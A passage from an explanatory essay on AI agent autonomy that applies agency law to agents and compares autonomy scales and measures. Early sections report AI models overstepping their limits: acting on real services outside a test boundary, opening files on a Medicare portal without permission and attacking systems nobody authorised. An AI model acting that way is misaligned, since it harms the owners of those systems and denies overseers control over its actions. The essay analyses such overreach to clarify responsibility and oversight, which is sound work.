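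The model had improved in another respect, becoming less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and having it persist when it meets an obstacle. The Australian case illustrates the difficulty, since a research agent should try another source when a link is broken but should not try to get past a refusal, and the two may look similar to an agent.

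Despite the trade-off, a more capable model can overreach less. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra, which it released earlier in September, stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Express, implied and apparent authority

Courts dealt with agents who exceeded their instructions long before software existed. Under the common law, an agent's *actual authority* comes from what the principal communicates to the agent. This authority is *express* when the principal states it, as in "order valves for up to 5,000 dollars". It is *implied* when it covers whatever the agent needs to do to carry out those instructions, or what people in that position customarily do. Someone hired to buy valves may ask for quotes and agree to ordinary delivery charges, even if nobody mentioned either.

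Implied authority is useful for thinking about AI agents because nobody can give them complete instructions. With only express authority, they would have to ask about every delivery charge. Under American law, an agent's authority depends on whether the agent reasonably believed, from the principal's words and conduct, that the principal wanted the action.

The UK AI Security Institute applied a related criterion to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the institute considered some of the model's actions unsanctioned because they involved real services outside the test's boundary and because the task did not require them. But an action that the task does require can also be unauthorised. Suppose the Australian spending figures had existed only in non-public files. The model would have needed those files to answer the question, but a human researcher with the same assignment would have reported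 that the figures weren't available. Implied authority covers only the ordinary means of carrying out a task. OpenAI couldn't have expressly authorised the access either, because the files belonged to someone else.

A human security tester who had been assured that every system within reach was simulated could reasonably believe that her client wanted her to attack any of them. By this test of reasonable belief, Claude began within its authority from Anthropic, even though the three organisations had given it no permission. It exceeded that authority once the evidence made the belief unreasonable, which happened at a different point in each incident.

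That way of dividing the blame is sensible but hard to apply to software. A court can compare a valve buyer with other valve buyers, but AI agents have no comparable body of custom, and one model may miss what another readily infers. An operator who relies on implied authority therefore depends on the model's judgment of what is customary. Human security testers usually get a written list of the systems they may attack, and an AI agent needs one at least as much.

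*Apparent authority* comes from what the principal communicates to outsiders. Suppose the company tells a supplier that its agent handles all orders, and the agent then orders valves for 7,000 dollars without approval. The supplier can't see the agent's 5,000-dollar limit and has reasonably relied on the company's word, so the company will normally have to pay. The agent has still overreached, because apparent authority protects the supplier but doesn't give the agent permission. The agent's own assurance that it may spend 7,000 dollars would not create apparent authority, since the impression that the agent is authorized has to come from the company.

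To protect itself, the company can tell its suppliers about the limit or give the agent a verifiable credential that states it.

All of this applies to AI agents only by analogy, because software is not a legal person and the law generally treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. A human agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the people he misled, but a program can't pay compensation, so the loss falls on the company or the supplier.

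### Whether overreach counts as autonomy

If autonomy is defined as capability, a system that acts outside its authority is exercising more autonomy than its principal granted. Such action isn't autonomy at all if the term covers only what the principal granted. The two definitions suit different purposes.

Treating autonomy as granted authority is the right reading for deciding who is responsible. Without the concept of a grant, one could report that a model opened files on the Medicare portal, but not that nobody had given it permission. This reading also makes it harder for a company to present a breach as the machine's own initiative, because it raises the question of what the company authorised and how clearly it communicated the limits.

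Equating a system's autonomy with the authority it was granted is dangerous when people decide how to contain it. By that definition, the models in Anthropic's tests had no autonomy over real systems, and the people running the tests had not prepared for them to have any. Anthropic concluded that advanced agents can be a substantial threat even in an environment with only fictional scenarios. The people who build the barriers need to know what the agent could do if it ignored every instruction.

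When a model opens files it isn't authorized to open, it shows that it is able to do so. But a model that has never overreached may be either incapable of it or well behaved, so a company can't use a clean record to decide how strong its barriers should be.

To monitor an agent at work, the company has to compare its grant with its exercised autonomy. Let G be the set of decisions that the agent may settle alone, among those that came up in a month, and X the set that it did settle alone. Then

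overreach = X \ G

unused authority = G \ X

where X \ G contains the decisions that are in X but not in G. Suppose 100 decisions came up and the agent had authority to settle 80 of them alone. It settled 70 of those and needlessly escalated the other 10. It also settled 3 of the remaining 20 without permission. In total it settled 73 decisions, fewer than the 80 it was entitled to, so a report that gave only the totals would make it look cautious. The company needs the two errors separately, because an instruction to ask less often might reduce the 10 needless escalations but could easily increase the 3 cases of overreach.

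## Whether autonomy can be put on a single scale

Engineers speak of "Level 4" cars, and a company with several AI agents may want to know which is the most autonomous. To answer with one number, the company would have to combine each agent's permitted options, the classes of decision it covers, its authority over those decisions and its competence at making them.

### When one system ranks above another

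Suppose each system has a score on each of these four counts. Without further assumptions, system x ranks above system y only if

xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every count i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one

Mathematicians call such a ranking a *partial order* because it can leave some pairs unranked. Suppose the purchasing company runs three systems. The "kinds of choice" in the table are the part, quantity, supplier, delivery date and contract terms.

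| System | Permitted offers | Kinds of choice | Authority | Good decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison tool | 10 | 1 of 5 | Advises | 85% |
| Reorder program | 10 | 1 of 5 | Acts alone | 99% |
| Buying agent | 80 | 4 of 5 | Acts after approval | 90% |

The buying agent ranks above the comparison tool because it is higher on every count. The reorder program also ranks above the tool because it ties on two counts and is higher on the others. But the rule does not rank the reorder program against the buying agent, because the agent has more options and makes more kinds of choice, while the program has more authority and makes fewer mistakes.

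To give every system a level, the company has to turn the counts into points and choose a weight for each. Suppose it awards one point for every ten offers, two for each kind of choice, and two for each step up from advising (the lowest of five forms of authority) toward acting alone. For competence, it starts at ten points and subtracts half a point for each percent of decisions that are bad.

| System | Options | Choices | Authority | Competence | Average | Average with authority counted twice |
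| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison tool | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Reorder program | 1 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Buying agent | 8 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

With equal weights, the buying agent is the most autonomous system. If authority gets double weight, the reorder program ranks first instead. When the other three counts share the remaining weight equally, the reorder program ranks above the buying agent once authority has more than about 32 percent of the total. The comparison tool ranks last under any positive weights, because the other two systems rank above it even before weights are applied.

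The way points are assigned also affects the ranking. If the company measures options in bits, the reorder program gets 3.3 points for its 10 offers and the buying agent gets 6.3 for its 80. The program then ranks higher even with equal weights. Using each system's lowest score as its level would avoid weights, but someone would still have to decide that four points of authority are worth the same as four points of competence.

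Unranked pairs are likely to be common. If four counts varied independently and never tied, one system would be higher than the other on all four in only one pair in eight (2 × ½⁴). Real counts probably rise together somewhat, since companies tend to give more authority to systems that decide well, so more than one pair in eight should have a clear order.

Even a single measure of autonomy may not rank every pair of robots. Goodrich and colleagues base levels of autonomy only on a robot's success potential. One robot has a higher level than another only if it can succeed in every way the other can, and in at least one more. In a simulation, they tested three programs on a robot that had to cross a grid but moved in the intended direction only 40 percent of the time. Each program made 50 attempts, and on each attempt they gave all three the same sequence of random numbers.

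Program 1 reached the goal every time program 2 did, and on other attempts too, so it has the higher level. Program 3 reached the goal only twice, but one of those was an attempt on which both others failed. Program 1 therefore doesn't rank above program 3, although it succeeded far more often. Goodrich and colleagues admit that this may seem counter-intuitive, but they see a use for it because a group of robots can exploit such differences. Ranking by success rate would put program 1 above program 3, but it would hide the attempt on which only program 3 succeeded.

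### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

In 2012, a Defense Science Board task force recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. The task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of such levels and had seen the armed services spend a good deal of time and money on competing definitions.

Its main argument was that designers decide separately for each function how to divide the work between people and computers. A mission involves many functions, often at the same time, and the division of work can differ between them and change during the mission. An uncrewed aircraft might follow its route by itself while a person interprets its camera images and a commander decides whether to change the target. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the aircraft would be near the top for navigation and near the bottom for choosing targets at the same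 time.

The task force thought that military planners had misread Sheridan. He had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine share work at a given time, but the planners treated it as a development plan in which a whole vehicle moves up from one level to the next, each harder to build than the last.

Such plans also focus attention on the machine rather than on how it works with people. A team that has to reach "level 6" will add functions to the vehicle, even if a clearer display for its operator would do more for the mission. The task force blamed this focus for brittle designs that need extra staff whenever conditions change. It also thought that levels encouraged commanders to imagine machines that nobody supervises.

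The argument about separate functions is hard to answer if the level is meant to describe a whole vehicle. It doesn't count against giving a level to a single function, which is how the task force understood Sheridan's scale. The claim that levels lead to bad designs is less secure, because it relies on what the task force observed in the services, and engineers can produce a brittle design without using levels.

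### Three views in place of levels

The task force proposed that designers examine a system from three views. The *cognitive echelon* view covers the people at each rank who use the system. A vehicle operator controls movement and sensors, a team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a commander assesses the whole situation. By 2012, designers had automated mostly the operator's work. Commanders' staffs still assigned dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although planning software is well suited to that job.

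The *timeline* view follows the mission from start to finish. Software might plan the route, handle the take-off, watch for changes that make the plan obsolete, then fly the aircraft back and land it. A person can take over in one phase and hand back control in the next.

The *trade space* view covers five balances that extra autonomy can upset:

| Balance | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Best performance in expected conditions, or resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes brittle |
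| Efficient or thorough planning | The system gets locked into the wrong plan |
| Centralised or distributed action | Coordination becomes expensive |
| Local or global view | People get too much data and decide more slowly |
| Short-term or long-term goals | Collaboration breaks down |

The task force illustrated the first balance with uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft. The original plans were for 20 patrol orbits, but demand grew to 85, around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single air patrol. An autonomy level assigned to the aircraft would not have shown how many people were needed to support it.

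If the purchasing company used the first two views, it could draw a grid with rows for the buyer, the purchasing manager and the finance director, and columns for searching, ordering and receiving goods. Each cell would list what the agent does and what the person does. Unlike a single level, the grid would show who handles which function and when. The company would have to add the agent's spending limit and how often the agent chooses well.

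These views also don't rank designs. Two designs that differ in nine cells are harder to rank than two that differ on four counts. The task force wanted to improve designs, and designers need a ranking less than regulators do.

### The seven myths

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* took up the board's case a year later. The seven beliefs that Bradshaw and colleagues reject are, roughly:

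1. Autonomy has only one dimension.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning development.
3. Autonomy is a component that one can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
5. Full autonomy would make collaboration between people and machines unnecessary.
6. Autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human abilities.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

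Their strongest argument against levels is a version of the ranking argument. They point out that levels "aren't consistently ordinal", meaning that it isn't always clear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale. A machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness, which they call *over-trust* because people have given the machine more freedom than it can handle. The reverse is *under-reliance*, as with the Mars rovers. A single middle level could describe either case, though the first machine should have less freedom and the second should have more.

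Designers should therefore try to raise both together, but even a machine that is high on both can cause trouble if the people working with it can't tell what it is doing or predict what it will do next. Most scales of autonomy leave out this third dimension.

Levels can also mislead people about the work that remains. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that automation changes the human's job, whereas a scale that removes one human task at each step implies that everything else stays the same. Someone with a household robot no longer does the chore but has to set the robot's goals and monitor its progress. Bradshaw and colleagues also cite the "law of stretched systems", which holds that people use any improvement to do more work at a faster pace. A manager who no longer has to approve 50 orders a day may soon be responsible for 500 that she hasn't seen.

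Some of their other objections are less damaging. They are right that levels give designers too little guidance, but a thermometer reading doesn't determine a patient's treatment either. The article responds to the board's report and quotes it at length, so the two are not independent assessments.

### What levels are good for

People who defend levels usually have regulators in mind. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that without gradations, regulators might hold very different agents to the same standard, which would burden some needlessly and leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. An agent that can do only one automated task might need no more than periodic review, while a highly autonomous one might need continuous monitoring and a way to override it.

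Levels can also help to assign duties. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, expect measurements to make it easier to divide accountability and liability between an agent's developer and its users. A level is also quick to communicate. A new employee can remember "level 2, so check everything" more easily than a table of limits.

None of this refutes the ranking argument. A regulator who decides which agents need a licence has to draw a line, and by drawing it she weighs the counts against each other. She can defend her weights if they follow from a purpose, such as preventing injuries. Another regulator worried about fraud could reasonably use different weights and rank the same agents differently.

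### The ladder for driving

Levels work best when the class of decision is fixed. The best-known example is J3016, the standard for automated driving from the engineering association SAE International. It has six levels:

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over if the system can't continue | Where the system works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Human | – | – |
| 1 | Human, with one aid such as steering support | Human | Stated conditions |
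| 2 | System steers and controls speed while the human stays engaged | Human | Stated conditions |
| 3 | System | Human | Stated conditions |
| 4 | System | System | Stated conditions |
| 5 | System | System | Everywhere |

Cihon and colleagues explain that the levels differ in responsibility for the driving task, responsibility for the *fallback* when something goes wrong, and the limits on where the system operates. The standard calls those limits the *operational design domain*, which might cover, for example, certain motorways in daylight and dry weather.

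The driving levels avoid much of what the Defense Science Board objected to, because driving is one task with a fairly settled list of parts, such as steering, braking and watching for hazards. The levels also set out what people have to do. At level 3, the person in the driving seat must be ready to take over, but at level 4 the system has to cope by itself within its domain.

People can easily read too much into the level number, because the six levels of driving automation combine three criteria. From level 2 to 3 the system takes over the driving task, from 3 to 4 it takes over the fallback, and from 4 to 5 it is no longer limited to a particular domain. A car that could drive anywhere but needed a human fallback would be ahead of a level-4 car on domain but behind it on fallback. The levels look like a single scale because they leave out such combinations.

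Level 4 also covers domains of very different sizes. A shuttle that follows one private road at walking pace and a taxi that serves a whole city can both be at level 4. The shuttle may work in far fewer places than the steering support in a level-2 car, which a driver can use on most motorways. Anyone comparing two level-4 systems therefore also needs to know their domains.

The levels specify who is responsible, not how competent the system is, so a level-4 car that crashes often is still at level 4. A higher level isn't necessarily safer, either. A level-3 driver may have had nothing to do for an hour before she has to take over, which could make her a worse safeguard than a level-2 driver, who has had to stay engaged all along.

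J3016 is harder to apply outside driving. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted it into six levels for AI agents in general, from A.0 (no autonomy) to A.5 (full autonomy). At A.3, an agent can perform "the majority of tasks" independently but needs its principal's input for critical decisions. "The majority of tasks" would refer to a known list for a car, but for an agent that writes code, answers email and books travel, it isn't clear which tasks to count or whether deleting a database counts the same as sending a reminder.

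### Ladders for human jobs

Employers have long used single scales of discretion for people. A prototype of SFIA 9, a framework for describing skills in digital work, defines autonomy as the degree of personal discretion and independence in a role and divides it into seven levels. At level 1, people follow specific instructions and ask for guidance when something unexpected happens. At level 3, a manager reviews their work at agreed milestones. At level 5, they initiate their own work within agreed budgets, and at level 7 they set the organisation's strategy.

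Like ExxonMobil's allowed levels, this scale combines the amount of supervision with the scope of the work. This causes few problems in human careers because the two usually rise together. But a program that reorders printer paper unsupervised would not fit any level. The scale covers authority and, to some degree, the classes of decision, but it includes competence only as something the employer assumes.

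In the 1950s, Elliott Jaques, a psychoanalyst who studied industrial organisations, proposed a single number, the *time-span of discretion*. It is roughly the longest someone in a job can use their own judgment before a manager would discover that it was poor. A clerk whose supervisor checks every order in the evening has a time-span of a day. A manager who chooses a supplier for a three-year contract may have a time-span of several years, since a bad choice could look fine until the contract is nearly over. Jaques reported that people in jobs with the same time-span tended to name similar pay as fair, even in different occupations, though later researchers disagreed about how well this held.

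The measure requires no weights, and it captures how long a bad decision can go undetected, which most scales of autonomy miss. It would be high for the purchasing agent that makes a company dependent on one supplier over two years. It leaves out which options the person may choose, how likely a bad choice is and how much harm it could do. For example, a person responsible for a garden and a person responsible for a nuclear power station could both have a time-span of a year.

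Time-span also works less well for machines, because they work at a different speed. Suppose a manager reviews a human buyer's orders and an agent's orders every Friday. Both have a time-span of about a week, but the buyer places 40 orders in that time and the agent could place 4,000. For the agent, the number of decisions between reviews would be a better guide to its discretion than the number of days.

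### Profiles of AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't try to reduce an agent to one number. They give it a profile with four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). They rated four systems, most of them well behind current models:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum |
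| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

The sums are not part of their framework, and the profiles show why relying on them would be unwise. Only three of the six pairs have a clear order: Claude ranks above both ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The car and Claude have no clear order because the car is higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. In the sums, the car leads by one point if all dimensions count equally, the two tie at 16 if generality counts double, and Claude leads by 19 to 18 if generality counts triple.

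One of the four dimensions already contains a weighted sum. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive efficacy from an agent's impact within its environment and from the kind of environment:

| Impact | Simulated | Through people | Physical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the top row, the table's score rises by one point with each step down or to the right. An agent with constrained impact on the physical world therefore gets the same 3 as an agent with complete control of a simulation. If the environment counted double, the first agent would get 5 and the second would still get 3, which seems closer to what a safety regulator would want. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses, and suggest that other factors, including speed and reversibility,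 could improve the table.

A profile captures more of an agent's decision authority than a level does. The autonomy rating covers the degree of human involvement, and efficacy and generality give some idea of the agent's options and the range of its decisions. But the profile doesn't specify which decisions the agent is allowed to make. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, although AlphaGo could only choose moves in a game and Claude could operate a computer. The profile also leaves out the success rate for each class of decision and the limits an operator has set.

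The same model can also have several profiles. If an operator gives it a new tool or deploys it in a service with hundreds of millions of users, its efficacy may rise sharply. A rating of the model alone would not reflect these changes, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly in each deployment.

### Scoring an agent by its code

Cihon and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't require running the agent, since tests are expensive and an agent can do harm during them. They read the software that connects a language model to its tools and score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

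| Attribute | Lower | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code |
| Environment | Restricted network, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps between agents | No limit on their interactions |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Displays or explanations for the user | No logs |

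The first two attributes concern an agent's impact, and the other three concern oversight. A reviewer can often score an attribute from a single setting. For example, in AutoGen, the open-source framework in the study, one setting determines whether an agent always asks for human input, asks only when it is about to finish, or never asks.

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight got the highest score for actions, meaning they could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest score for human involvement, meaning they never had to consult a user. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was highest for orchestration (0.67). It was lowest for actions (0.30) because developers can add custom tools that are hard to trace in the code. This was a small pilot with software from early 2025,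 but low agreement on what an agent can do is a serious weakness in a measure of its autonomy.

The results again include systems that cannot be clearly ranked by autonomy. Two applications, Langflow and GPT-Academic, got the highest score for actions, environment and orchestration. Langflow never consulted its user while GPT-Academic always did, which makes Langflow more autonomous. But Langflow's work was easier for users to see, which counts as less autonomy under this method.

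Of the measures for AI agents, the code-based one by Cihon and colleagues comes closest to measuring the decision authority an agent has been granted, because an operator's settings are partly in the code. It covers permitted actions, barriers and approval requirements, but not which decisions need approval. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several ways to find information is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. This can't be determined from their scores, because the answer depends on what each approval covers.

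Code can also give a false impression of human control. An agent set to "always" ask for input can continue without it after a delay if the developer has configured an automatic reply. An application may have one agent that talks to the user while others work without consulting anyone. Reviewers who read only the code cannot know whether the user understands the requests or reads the logs. The method also leaves out competence, so an agent that always fails gets the same score as one that always succeeds.

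### One agent on four scales

The most recent comparison is in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026 by Mia Lassiter and Brinnae Bent. It organises metrics and benchmarks under five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. For autonomy alone it presents four scales, each with a different basis. The purchasing agent, with its 5,000-dollar limit, would fit them roughly as follows:

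| Basis of the scale | Source | Where the agent fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks the agent performs | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 of 5: does most tasks alone, needs input on critical ones |
| The agent's role | Morris and colleagues | 4 of 5: an "expert" that leads the work while a human guides it |
| The user's role | Feng and colleagues | 4 of 5: the manager is an approver |
| Who decides to act | OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | Highest of 4 for cheap orders, second lowest for expensive ones |

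All four scales describe how the agent and a person divide the work. Only the OECD's gives two ratings here, because it applies to a single action and the agent's authority depends on the price. The other three describe the agent as a whole, so they leave out the 5,000-dollar limit. If the company raised the limit to 8,000 dollars, the agent's level would probably stay the same on all three.

The survey notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, which leave out the agent's grant.

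The survey also lists a measure of exercised autonomy, the *human intervention rate*, which is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to approve, undo or correct something. If the purchasing manager steps in on 20 of 100 orders, the rate is 20 percent. The rate is easy to calculate and depends on what happened rather than on how someone interprets a description of the agent. But it falls whenever the supervisor intervenes less, whatever the reason. If the manager usually corrects orders after the agent has placed them, the rate will drop while the manager is on holiday, and the agent will look more autonomous even though its grant and competence haven't changed.
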